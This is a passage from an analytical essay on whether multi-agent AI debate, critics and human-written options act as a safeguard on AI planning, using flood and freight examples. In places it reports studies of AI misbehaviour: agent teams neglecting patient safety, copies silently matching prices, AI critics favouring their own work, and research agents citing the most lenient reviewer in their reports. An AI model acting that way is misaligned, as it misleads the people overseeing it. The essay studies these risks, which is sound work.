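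*KT* + (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*r*

single answers. With three agents, three rounds and an *r* of 0.5, the agents write nine answers and make 12 extra readings at half the cost of an answer, for a total of 9 + 6 = 15. If each agent rereads every earlier message instead of only the latest ones, the total is 22.5. The number of readings grows with the square of the number of agents, so ten agents who read only the latest messages use as many tokens as 120 single answers.

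The safeguard can cost less than this. In the flood example, three proposers and two critics cost only 4.2 times as much as one planner, because each critic read each plan once and there were no replies.

Debate also adds latency, because each round has to wait for the one before. *MADIAVE* (Huang and Caragea, 2025) timed six models and found that one exchange of answers took 1.8 to 2.6 times as long as a single answer. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the time rose from 3.7 to 8.0 seconds. That delay would be unacceptable in high-speed trading but would hardly matter to a freight company whose drivers need hours to write their own routes.

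### What debate adds at the same budget

A group of agents may beat a single answer only because it uses more computation. A budget-matched comparison removes this advantage by letting the single system use as much computation as the group, for example by answering several times and taking a vote.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined the results of nine published studies. Five of them compared groups of agents both with a single answer and with several independent answers combined, usually by a vote. The groups beat the single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of those they did not beat the combined answers. Most of those 53 wins over the single answer were small, and only 15 were clearly larger than chance variation. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so the sample is probably biased against groups. But inventors may be too generous to their own methods. One method beat its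 inventors' baselines by 8.9 percentage points but trailed by 2.4 points in a later audit.

*Debate or Vote* by Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), one of the nine studies, compared a single answer, a debate among five agents, and a vote over the five answers that the debaters gave before they saw each other's work. Averaged over 14 pairings of a model with a benchmark, the single answer was right 67.0% of the time, the debate 71.5% and the vote 74.7%. The debate improved on a single answer only because it began with five, and the discussion made the result worse.

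Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, tested 23 models from eleven model families. They compared a three-round debate among three agents, which produces nine answers, with a vote over nine independent answers from the same model. On average over four tasks, a single answer scored 80.4%, debate 84.4% and the vote 84.8%. Debate used 3.4 times as many tokens as the vote and took 1.6 times as long. Nearly all of debate's benefit came from the first exchange of answers. A fifth task, writing short biographies, is the most similar to writing a plan. On that task, debate raised the share of checkable claims that were correct only from 54.6% to 55.6%, which could easily be chance.

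Ferreira and colleagues chose small models because stronger ones already score so highly on these benchmarks that debate has little left to improve. Their results are therefore weak evidence about today's best models, which may be better at recognising a good argument.

Another fair comparison is between debate and self-correction, in which each agent reconsiders its own answer without seeing anyone else's. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) compared the two using teams of ten copies of a small model. Debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as self-correction, for equal or lower accuracy. Agents often adopted the majority's answer, in up to 85.5% of cases. In the worst case, the share of questions that at least one agent had answered correctly was 32 percentage points higher than the team's final score.

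Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiment measured how this conformity affects visible disagreement. Five copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, debated 250 difficult multiple-choice questions for three rounds. They scored 56.7% using about 19,600 tokens per question, while a vote over 16 independent answers scored about 58% using 14,000. That difference is within the margin of error, but merging did clearly worse, scoring 7.2 points below a vote that used the same number of tokens. After debating, the five copies were unanimous and wrong on 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers.

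That last result matters more for the safeguard than the accuracy scores do. A council that receives three different plans knows it has something to investigate, but it may stop looking if all three match. Proposers should therefore finish their plans separately, and the council should see the original versions even if the proposers later revise them.

Huang and Caragea report that debate beat voting when GPT-4o inferred unstated features of 1,610 products, such as the neckline of a dress, from a photo and a title. With ten model calls for each method, voting scored 86.7% and a five-round debate between two agents scored 87.9%. However, they also list the same debate at 86.8%, and choosing the best round for each product category gives exactly 87.9%. At 86.8%, debate gets about two more products right than voting.

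Their shorter debate is better evidence. Two agents scored 87.4% after two rounds and got about twelve more products right than the vote, with four calls instead of ten. Some of that lead may be luck, since two rounds was the best of the four lengths they tried. But a brief exchange may well help when one agent detects something in the photo that the other missed.

Long sequences of work by one agent can also be poor value. Dong and Shigida (2026), in *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning*, gave AI systems up to $2 for each of 216 competitive programming problems. Making many independent attempts solved more problems per dollar than using one agent that could run and debug its code, or three such agents sharing the budget. They show that if a method costs *c* dollars per attempt and succeeds with probability *p*, the best method to repeat is the one with the highest −ln(1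 − *p*)/*c*. Suppose a quick attempt costs 10 cents and works 20% of the time, while a thorough one costs 50 cents and works 60% of the time. Five quick attempts cost the same as one thorough one and have a 67% chance of at least one success, if they are independent.

This calculation assumes that recognising the successful attempt takes no effort. A programming contest has an automatic judge to do this, but a freight company with five routes does not, so each extra plan also takes up a manager's time.

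### Paying for a second opinion only in doubtful cases

Most questions don't need a debate. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one model answers alone, and the system then checks how much probability the model gave to the words of its answer. If the probability is high, the process stops. If it is low, a second agent challenges the answer and the first one revises it. If the probability is still low, another agent offers support, and the system can finally call on an expert agent.

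On 500 mathematics problems with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, this selective method used about 1,100 tokens per problem, compared with 700 for a single answer, 5,200 for a vote over seven answers and 11,800 for a full debate. It was also the most accurate, at 87.2%, against 80.0% for a single answer, 86.4% for the vote and 74.8% for the full debate. With OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, it beat both the vote and the debate by only 0.4 points, but again used far fewer tokens.

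An alignment tax of less than 60% is much easier to bear than one of several hundred per cent, so selective debate could be one of the less burdensome ways for the safeguard to survive. Its weakness is that the first planner's confidence determines when anyone else gets involved. When Yoa and colleagues grouped answers by this measure, about one in seven answers in the most confident group was wrong. A planner that habitually proposes walls may also be very confident. The budget threshold and random sampling suggested earlier for the flood council would avoid this problem, because neither depends on the planner's confidence.

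### How many independent proposers there really are

A formula from survey statistics, which Leslie Kish published in 1965, estimates how many independent proposers a group with correlated errors is worth:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Here *n* is the number of proposers and ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two of them, from 0 if they err independently to 1 if they always err together. Five proposers with a correlation of 0.6 count as 5/3.4, or about 1.5 independent proposers. Adding more helps very little, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, or about 1.67 here.

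| Proposers | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.6 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 4.2 | 1.6 | 1.1 |

The formula gives the reliability of an average, but the council wants to know how often every proposer omits the farmland. Suppose again that each omits it 30% of the time, and that the proposers behave identically in 60% of cases and independently in the rest, which gives a correlation of 0.6. Two proposers then both omit it 21.6% of the time, and five all omit it 18.1% of the time. Adding a second proposer cuts the risk by 8.4 percentage points, and adding three more cuts it by only another 3.5 in total. A council that needed to save money could therefore go from five proposers to two and lose little, provided it kept the two that were least alike.

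Copies of a single model often give very similar answers. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, applied Kish's formula to teams of up to 30 copies of a small model made by Alibaba. On hard multiple-choice questions, 30 debating copies gave about as much variety of answers as 1.2 independent agents. The copies agreed almost completely even before the debate. On mathematics problems with free numerical answers, 30 copies that revised their answers without seeing one another's gave about as much variety as six independent agents, and debate reduced this to 1.8. The figure of six overstates the useful variety, because many of the different answers were different mistakes. When answers were scored as right or wrong, extra copies soon stopped adding independent evidence in every condition.

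Ferreira and colleagues tried to create variety by giving each copy a different personality, with instructions such as writing like a Zen master who speaks in riddles. On three of the tasks, teams with three nearly identical personalities scored 4 to 7 points lower than teams with none, and making the personalities more different recovered only part of the loss. Changing how randomly each copy chose its words made no difference. In debates, teams that mixed different models overturned 64% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 43% for teams of copies. But a vote over independent answers from the same mixed teams still beat their debates by about one point.

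Using models from different makers does not guarantee independence either. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined answers from 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. On the smaller leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. On the larger one, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more on their errors, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies with different designs. A city that chooses the best available proposers is therefore likely to get the ones that are most alike.

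Random choice is a weak baseline, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Tieman and Markou's *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) allowed for this by checking how often other models chose the same wrong answer. It compared 38 models on ten benchmarks, on a scale from 0 (no more shared errors than expected) to 1 (the maximum possible). The most similar fifth of model pairs scored 0.167 and the least similar fifth 0.086. These figures are much less alarming than 60%, but partly because the correction counts shared errors as expected when most models make them. Such errors still endanger the council if every model in it makes them.

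Tieman and Markou measured similarity by compressing two models' texts together, because texts with the same underlying patterns compress better as a pair. Pairs whose answers differed most in meaning shared about as many errors as pairs whose answers differed least, so differences in meaning alone did not help predict shared errors. A buyer who reads sample plans and picks the two that sound most different may therefore gain less independence than expected.

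In a test of Colombian law, models' errors were so correlated that voting did worse than using the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions.

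Multiple-choice tests make it too easy to include the right answer somewhere, so the 98.4% is a poor guide to how well the safeguard would work, even though the safeguard presents options to people instead of counting votes. With four options, 15 random guesses would include the right one 98.7% of the time. A flood plan has no fixed list of options, so a group of proposers can easily miss the best one.

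Kim and colleagues' simulation of hiring is a closer comparison. AI models ranked job applicants, and each firm interviewed its top quarter. With 20 firms, each using a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked applicants at random. Some of the overlap in rejections is reasonable, because some applicants were a poor fit for the job. But a good applicant whom every model ranks low is in the same position as the farmland, and adding another firm with another model may not help.

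Different models' responses to creative tasks are also much more similar to each other than people's are, according to a 2025 study by Wenger and Kenett that Kim and colleagues cite. The council's residents may therefore have to supply part of the variety it needs.

### Information that only one proposer has

Proposers can also differ in what they know, and a hidden-profile test measures whether a group can use those differences. *Assessing Collective Reasoning in Multi-Agent LLMs via Hidden Profile Tasks* (2025) takes the design from social psychology research on human groups. For example, four agents might have to choose between two buildings. They all know some facts that favour the first, but each also has a private fact that favours the second. The second is clearly better when all the facts are combined, but the agents choose the first if they discuss only what they all know.

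Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a test of four-agent groups, with 400 episodes for each model. The agents discussed decisions such as hiring, investment and buying property, and then voted. Groups using Anthropic's Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups using the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

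Sajjadi Mohammadabadi ran a harder version with five copies of Llama 3.1 8B, in which each agent had two private facts and there were four options. After a debate, the group was right 18% of the time, which is worse than guessing, while one copy with all the facts was right 92.5% of the time. All five agents mentioned all of their private facts in only 6% of cases. Once all five favoured the wrong option, an agent had a 4% chance of changing its answer, compared with 63% when the messages it read came from unrelated problems.

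A single planner with complete information beat every group whose members had to share theirs. This supports giving each proposer the full file, which costs little when the file is digital. But the file won't include knowledge that nobody has recorded, such as a resident's memory of which underpass floods first. In a discussion, that fact could go unmentioned or fail to change anyone's mind. If the resident writes it into a plan beforehand, the council at least has a record of it. The large gap between Mythos 5 and the other models suggests that stronger systems may handle such facts better.

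### Whether mutual criticism makes a team safer

A critic that shares the proposer's errors will approve them. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark other models' answers, it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given, and so overstated the accuracy of weaker models, particularly those from its own company. An adversarial critic from the same company as the proposer is therefore a poor choice, though it may be the cheapest and easiest to add.

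In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested criticism on tasks in which safety and profit conflict. In one, AI agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 95% of them would therefore cost at least $1,445 per patient on average, so the agents had to choose which goal to sacrifice.

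A single agent usually put more weight on catching sepsis than a team of copies of the same model did. In each team, a manager split the work into eight parts for eight programmers. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's program caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program did. The gap was about 35 points for two other Claude models and 5 points or less for two weaker ones. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, so a small gap on one task did not predict a small gap on the other.

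Srinivasan and colleagues then tried three forms of review: a separate reviewer for each programmer, programmers who reviewed each other, and a manager who reviewed everything. None reliably closed the gap, even when the researchers told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. The most reliable remedy combined a document of safety requirements with a safety lead, a programmer responsible for the safety of the finished system who could change any part of it.

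The agents' records suggest why teams did worse. Team members were less likely to test the whole program or notice that it was missing sepsis cases. When they did notice, they were less likely to fix the problem, because it lay outside their assigned part. On the sepsis task, these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap between a single agent and a team. The link was weaker on the news task.

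The experiment used only Claude models, and its teams divided up one plan instead of writing rival ones. It also treated the single agent's decision as the standard to match, which makes sense only if that agent is trustworthy. Even so, the results are a reason to doubt that more critics mean more safety. If one critic of the flood plan checks the tide forecast and another checks the budget, each may notice that water will reach the next district and leave the problem to someone else. The council would probably do better with one critic who is responsible for the whole plan and can send it back.

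### A planner that leaves something out

A planner could steer decisions by lying or by omitting information. Anthropic tested lying by having an agent make ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scouts whose information partly overlapped. One scout sometimes lied, and nobody warned the agent. As the scout lied more often, Mythos 5's accuracy on routes stayed near 85%, while accuracy for Anthropic's Sonnet models fell to 62%. Overlapping sources can therefore protect a capable reader from false statements, because a lie eventually contradicts an honest report.

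Omissions don't create contradictions, so finding them takes a second search. Another Anthropic experiment gives some indication of how often a second search might work. A group of 45 agents with a shared forum searched 15 software projects for security flaws and found 266. Separate agents, each assigned part of the same projects, found 21. Twelve flaws appeared in both lists, so the separate agents found nine that the much larger group had missed, even though the group used about four times as many tokens. Both arrangements used the same model, which suggests that different instructions can uncover some omissions without a second supplier.

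That works for flaws that a model can recognise when it looks in the right place. It is less promising if the model tends to reject an option wherever it looks, or has aims of its own. Copies may also work together without being told to. In Anthropic's pricing experiments, agents that each had to maximise their own profit matched one another's prices to the penny, even after they could no longer communicate directly.

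Most of the experiments in this field can't detect these dangers. Asking one strong model several times and taking a vote does best in them. This method is cheap, needs only one supplier and corrects random errors. Using models from several makers requires several contracts, may include weaker systems and can lower the score, as it did in the test of Colombian law. A company that chose its safeguard by benchmark results would therefore have good reason to replace models from rival makers with repeated samples from one model, even though those samples wouldn't supply an option that the model never considers.

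## Experiments on people who generate options and criticise plans under time pressure

People may think of an option that an AI model never considers. In the freight example, the drivers and dispatchers accounted for half of the reduction in risk and nearly all of the delay, though both figures were invented. Psychologists and management researchers have spent decades studying how people criticise plans and write rival ones. Their results suggest that human input is often worth having, and that the time and effort it takes depend heavily on when and how an organisation asks for it.

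### Criticism and counter-plans

In devil's advocacy, part of a group proposes a plan and the rest attack it without proposing anything else. In dialectical inquiry, the second subgroup writes a rival plan based on opposite assumptions, and the two sides debate before they settle on a final version. A consensus group talks until everyone accepts a solution. If the plan were to build a flood wall, a devil's advocate might dispute the tide forecast. A group using dialectical inquiry would have to ask what the city should do if walls were a mistake, and it might then consider the farmland upstream.

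Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan compared these methods in a laboratory study, *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making* (1986). Both methods that forced a conflict produced better recommendations and better underlying assumptions than consensus did, and dialectical inquiry produced the best assumptions. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted their group's decision more readily and were more eager to work together again.

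A follow-up study, *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making* (Schweiger and Sandberg, 1989), helps to explain the difference in quality by comparing each group's work with the average of what its members had produced individually. Groups that used either conflict method did significantly better than their average member, but consensus groups did not. An ordinary meeting may therefore add very little to what the people in it already thought.

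Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, report that in past research both conflict methods improved on approaches in which an expert recommends a plan that nobody challenges. This is the comparison closest to a single trusted planner.

There is less evidence on time. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complex planning task. The devil's advocacy groups produced better assumptions than the dialectical inquiry groups but took longer to write their plans. The finding on assumptions reverses the 1986 result, so it is not clear which method is better. The finding on time means that writing a counter-plan, as dialectical inquiry groups do, need not take longer than criticism alone.

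People do not always dislike the conflict. In *The Boundaries Extended* (1991), business students and experienced managers ran simulated companies. Dialectical inquiry left the companies in the best long-term position, and participants were more satisfied with it than with either alternative. This may be because players in a business game can see what they gained from the argument, while a council planning for the next fifty years cannot.

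The pooled evidence on whether disagreement helps is mixed. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) cite a 1990 review by Schwenk, which found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than those who were not. De Dreu and Weingart expected disagreement about the work to help teams, but their own meta-analysis found that teams with more of it tended to perform worse (a correlation of about −0.23) and to be less satisfied (about −0.32). A larger meta-analysis, *The Paradox of Intragroup Conflict* (de Wit, Greer and Jehn, 2012), found almost no relationship between this kind of disagreement and performance on average. The relationship was more favourable in top management teams and where arguments about the task did not become personal.

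These findings are compatible. Most of the studies in the meta-analyses surveyed existing teams about how much they argued, and a team whose project is failing has more to argue about. The laboratory studies told people to disagree during a single decision, which is closer to what the safeguard requires. They still suggest a problem that a company's accounts would miss. If the drivers come to resent the sessions in which others criticise their routes, they may stop offering routes long before anyone calculates whether the sessions pay for themselves.

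### Assigned and sincere dissent

An adversarial critic is assigned to attack a plan. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, tested whether an assigned critic works as well as a sincere one. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes the procedure. Each participant believed she was discussing a legal case with three other people, but the experimenters had written the others' arguments in advance. On the first ballot, two of the others agreed with her that compensation should be low. The third either agreed too or argued for high compensation. Some participants learned that this dissenter was sincere, and others that the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate, but the dissenter's arguments were identical. Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case, and the researchers counted these and separated original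 thoughts from paraphrases of what others had said.

The devil's advocate mostly prompted people to find more support for the view they already held. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, then varied what participants knew about the advocate's real opinion: the advocate privately agreed with the assigned argument, privately disagreed, or did not say. This time the measure was the quantity and quality of participants' solutions, and a sincere minority did better than all three kinds of advocate. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth explains that someone playing a role does not stimulate others' thinking as a real opponent does, because nobody can properly argue with someone who is pretending.

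Sincere disagreement also changes what people choose to read. People tend to look for information that supports the option they prefer. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. Some groups agreed from the start, others had a minority that favoured a different option, and some of each kind used devil's advocacy. A real minority reduced the tendency to seek supporting information more than a devil's advocate did, partly because it made members less confident.

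An assigned critic can still be useful despite both results. Nemeth compared assigned critics with sincere dissenters, and the research that Schwenk reviewed found a devil's advocate better than none. But every AI critic has an assigned role, so councillors may discount its objections in the same way. *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (2024), by Chiang, Lu and colleagues, offers some evidence against this worry. In that study, an AI advocate that argued against another AI's recommendation showed promise in helping groups decide when to rely on the recommendation.

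AI planners can react to criticism much as Nemeth's participants did. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies in which agents had six days to answer the research question of an unpublished paper. AI reviewers found many of the faults that human experts later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats to their findings and continuing in the same direction, although both finished with more than half of their budget unspent. Two cases may not be typical, but they suggest that a critic needs to be able to force a new plan as well as comment on the current one.

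Although an organisation can't order sincere dissent, it can find out who already disagrees by having people write their options separately. The council then learns which residents favour the farmland before anyone has heard the majority's view, and those residents can argue for it at the meeting. Writing separately also avoids some problems of group work that Nemeth lists: people leave the work to others, lose ideas while waiting to speak and fear being judged. The same study, run in the United States and France, found that groups told to debate and criticise generally produced more ideas than groups that followed the usual brainstorming rule against criticism. It therefore makes sense for people to write alone first and argue afterwards.

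### Faster firms that weighed more options

The break-even rule assumes that extra options cause delay. The best-known evidence against this assumption is Eisenhardt's (1989) *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments*, a field study of eight microcomputer firms in 1984 and 1985. Markets and technology were changing so quickly that a firm could go bankrupt by deciding too late, and one of the eight did. Eisenhardt's team interviewed every member of each firm's top management about one or two major decisions, and reconstructed when each decision began and ended and which alternatives the executives had considered.

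| Firm | Decision | Months taken | Alternatives | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zap | Alliance | 3 | 4 | At once |
| Forefront | New product | 2 | 3 | At once |
| Promise | Strategy | 4 | 3 | At once |
| Triumph | Strategy | 1.5 | 4 | At once |
| Triumph | New product | 1.5 | 2 | At once |
| Omicron | Whether to change strategy | 12 | 2 | At once |
| Omicron | Which new strategy | 6 | 2 | At once |
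| Neutron | Alliance | 12 | 2 | One after another |
| Alpha | New product | 12 | 2 | One after another |
| Presidential | New product | 18 | 2 | One after another |

The five fast decisions took 2.4 months on average and had 3.2 alternatives. The five slow ones took 12 months and had two each. (Eisenhardt's text gives 2.8 and 14 months, which the individual figures do not quite reproduce.)

Eisenhardt gives four reasons why more options could save time. Comparing options shows their strengths and weaknesses more quickly than studying one alone. Executives with several options are less attached to any of them, so they drop a bad one sooner. They also have a fallback if their first choice fails. When Zap's preferred partner left the negotiations, its president quickly made a deal with the second choice, and a bank loan and a public share offering were ready if that failed too. Presidential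 spent nine months on one product idea, and when it collapsed the firm needed five more months to find another. Finally, the fast firms analysed each option briefly, while the slow ones spent most of their time on one option in depth.

This favours the safeguard, because AI proposers can produce several options simultaneously. When a second bridge closes, a freight company with three routes ready can switch to another at once, while a company with a single trusted planner has to ask for a new plan. An AI system may need only a few minutes to write one, though, and a fallback is much more valuable when finding a new option takes five months.

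Eisenhardt's proposition is stronger than her figures support. Two of the fast firms' alternatives were to leave things as they were. Without those, Forefront and Promise considered two options each, the same number as the slow firms, and only Zap, and Triumph in its strategy decision, considered more. Considering options at the same time wasn't enough to make a decision fast either. Triumph and Omicron each weighed two at once, but Triumph took six weeks to decide on its product and Omicron took six months to decide on its strategy.

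The fast firms also differed from the slow ones in many other ways. They tracked bookings, cash and engineering schedules daily or weekly, and their chief executives relied on one or two very experienced advisers. If the team could not agree, the chief executive and the manager most concerned made the choice. With eight firms and so many differences, nobody can separate the effect of considering alternatives from the rest. Competent managers may simply do all of these things and also decide quickly. Eisenhardt calls the evidence that speed improved performance "tenuous".

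*Strategic Decision Processes in High Velocity Environments*, an earlier study of four microcomputer firms, is not an independent test because Eisenhardt wrote it with Jay Bourgeois. Judge and Miller tested the finding independently in *Antecedents and Outcomes of Decision Speed in Different Environmental Contexts* (1991), which covered 32 organisations in several industries. Organisations that considered more alternatives at the same time again decided faster. But speed went with better performance only in the fast-moving industry, which suggests that a city would gain little from deciding quickly on flood defences. The results make it unlikely that extra options always cause serious delay, but they are still correlations, so they don't show that a slow organisation would speed up by considering more options.

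Executives at Promise sometimes supported options they opposed, or proposed options they did not believe in, to get them discussed, and the firm still decided in four months. Alongside Nemeth's finding, this suggests that an artificial counter-plan may work better than artificial criticism, because colleagues can assess a plan without caring whether its author believes in it.

### Experts who take the first workable option

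Many experienced people decide without comparing options. In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues interviewed fire commanders about difficult incidents and reconstructed 156 decision points. The commanders compared options side by side at fewer than 12% of them. More often, they recognised a familiar kind of fire, thought of an action that usually works and imagined carrying it out. If they foresaw a problem, they adjusted the action or considered the next one that came to mind. Klein calls this recognition-primed decision making.

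A list of four options would be dangerous for a fire commander with a minute to act, so Klein's finding is a serious objection to any rule that requires alternatives for every decision. Johnson and Raab's *Take the First* (2003) suggests that more options can do harm outside emergencies too. They showed young handball players a scene from a match, froze the video and asked what the player with the ball should do. The players' first ideas tended to be better than their later ones, and those who generated more options tended to make worse final choices.

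Klein's fire commanders had seen hundreds of fires and learned within minutes whether an action worked, while Eisenhardt's executives had months to make a choice that their firm might face only once. Kahneman and Klein, who had long disagreed about expert intuition, concluded in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that it can be trusted only where the environment is regular and people have had enough feedback to learn its patterns. A dispatcher who plans lorry routes every day probably meets those conditions on familiar roads, but nobody meets them when writing a fifty-year flood plan. Military planning rules follow similar logic in asking for several options but allowing fewer when time is short.

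Together, the two lines of research suggest a much cheaper way for people to generate options. Several people with different experience could each write down only their first workable option, which would give more useful variety than asking one person for several, since one person's fourth idea is usually poor. Suppose three dispatchers, at $40 an hour, each spend 15 minutes on this and add 15 minutes to the freight company's decision, at $1,000 an hour. The total cost is $280 instead of $5,200. Full human participation was worth $1,500 to the company, so the quick version is worth its cost if it delivers about a fifth of that benefit. No experiment has measured that fraction, but the prediction that competition removes people first depends on it, because a company has much less reason to drop a step that takes 15 minutes than one that takes five hours.

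### Writing options before seeing the AI's

Plans that people write after reading the AI's could cost just as much as plans written independently, yet add almost nothing. Studies of reliance on AI advice have directly tested whether it matters if people see the advice before or after forming their own answer, though mostly on tasks where people choose an answer rather than write a plan.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an early experiment of this kind, in which 199 people chose which ingredient to replace in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates, with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants saw the advice at once, with an explanation. Others had to wait for the advice, click to request it, or make their own choice first, which they could then revise. With these obstacles, which the researchers call cognitive forcing, people followed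 wrong advice less often than with explanations alone, but they still sometimes followed it. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that most reduced the following of wrong advice. The obstacles helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than they helped others.

A vendor that follows user ratings would therefore remove the step that protects users, for the same reason that ratings did not reveal harm in the conversations with Claude. The people who most needed the protection also benefited less from it than others did.

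Deciding before seeing the AI's answer makes people less accurate when the AI is right. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues tested this in *Who Goes First?* (2022) with 19 veterinary radiologists, who examined X-ray images with AI help. Those who had to record a provisional finding before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's second opinion, and they rated it as less useful. But they didn't take longer on the task, because they had to look at the image anyway and writing down what they saw added little.

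That last result won't transfer fully to planning, because reading an X-ray is part of checking the AI's answer, while inventing a flood plan is extra work that a councillor could skip. A dispatcher's task is closer to reading an X-ray, because the dispatcher already knows the road network.

Time pressure can also change which order is best. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2024), Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues had people solve logic puzzles with different types of AI help. Some types became more useful than others when time was short, and people who tended to over-rely on AI used them differently from others. A company may therefore need different rules for emergencies and ordinary days, and even for different dispatchers.

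In more recent studies, people generate ideas, which is closer to what the safeguard needs. In *Timing Matters* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 60 people came up with ideas for a writing task. Some used a language model from the beginning, and others used it only after thinking alone. The first group produced fewer original ideas, felt less able to be creative and took less credit for the result. *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2025) reanalysed earlier experiments and found that the ideas of people who used ChatGPT were usually more alike than those of people who worked without it, even though the earlier research had rated the individual ideas as more creative.

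Both studies used small creative tasks, not practical planning such as lorry routes or flood defences. Still, the Meincke result illustrates the problem the safeguard faces. A manager who judges each dispatcher's route separately may find that access to the AI's plan improved them all, and would notice the loss of variety only by comparing the routes and seeing that they all use the same road.

The easiest protection is therefore for the software to hide the AI's plans until everyone has finished writing their own. This adds little work if people were going to write plans anyway, though users may dislike it, and some will probably ask another chatbot for ideas while they wait.

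### AI critics that prefer AI-written plans

If a council receives too many plans to read, including some written by residents, it may ask an AI critic to rank them and look only at the top few. The ranking will then determine whether the council considers any human-written plans.

Epoch AI, a research group, tested six leading models on tasks from its own work, and its researchers graded the results by hand against the standard they expect of employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the October 2026 version of the test, in which the best models met about 65% of the requirements. They did better on clearly defined work than on tasks that needed judgement, and could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments someone could run. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that newer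 models still did not meet the employee standard on any task. In research tasks, the models also preferred their own output to better human work.

Human graders judged the work independently, so quality alone can't explain the models' preference. This makes the test more informative than many earlier ones, though the tasks came from a single organisation whose graders may favour their colleagues' style.

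*LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations*, an older study, tested whether models from the GPT-4 period favour their own writing. Each model scored its own summaries of articles and those from other sources. If GPT-4 gave a rival's summary 2.0 and its own 3.0, the researchers recorded 2/(2 + 3), or 0.4, where 0.5 would mean no preference. A figure below 0.5 could reflect bias, but it could also mean that GPT-4 wrote better summaries. The researchers therefore also trained models to recognise their own writing, and found that the better a model became at this, the more it favoured that writing.

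Greater capability does not seem to remove a model's bias towards its own work. In a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, described in Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), more advanced models were no less biased and were sometimes more so. A critic from a different company avoids strict self-preference, but may still favour AI writing in general. In *AI–AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025), language models chose between products, scientific papers and films on the basis of descriptions by a person or by a language model. The models chose the item with the AI-written description more often than a small group of human judges did.

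Even a moderate bias towards AI-written plans can push human options off a short list. Suppose a critic scores three AI-written plans and one from residents, all equally good on average, and each plan's score varies independently with a standard deviation of 10 points. A fair critic would put the residents' plan first 25% of the time. If the critic adds 5 points to every AI-written plan, that falls to about 14%, and if it adds 10, to about 7%. Adding more AI proposers lowers the residents' chances further, because their plan must then outscore more plans that receive the extra points.

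The bias would also distort the evidence about whether people are worth consulting. If a freight company's critic marks down good routes from its drivers, those routes will rarely reach the top of the ranking, and the company might stop asking drivers for them.

AI planners may make this worse by listening selectively to critics. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that, in the two research case studies, the agents gave too much weight to the most lenient of several AI reviewers and cited it in their final reports. One agent's review of its own paper usually returned a "weak reject", while the human experts rejected the work outright. The council should therefore receive every critique directly rather than through the planner's account.

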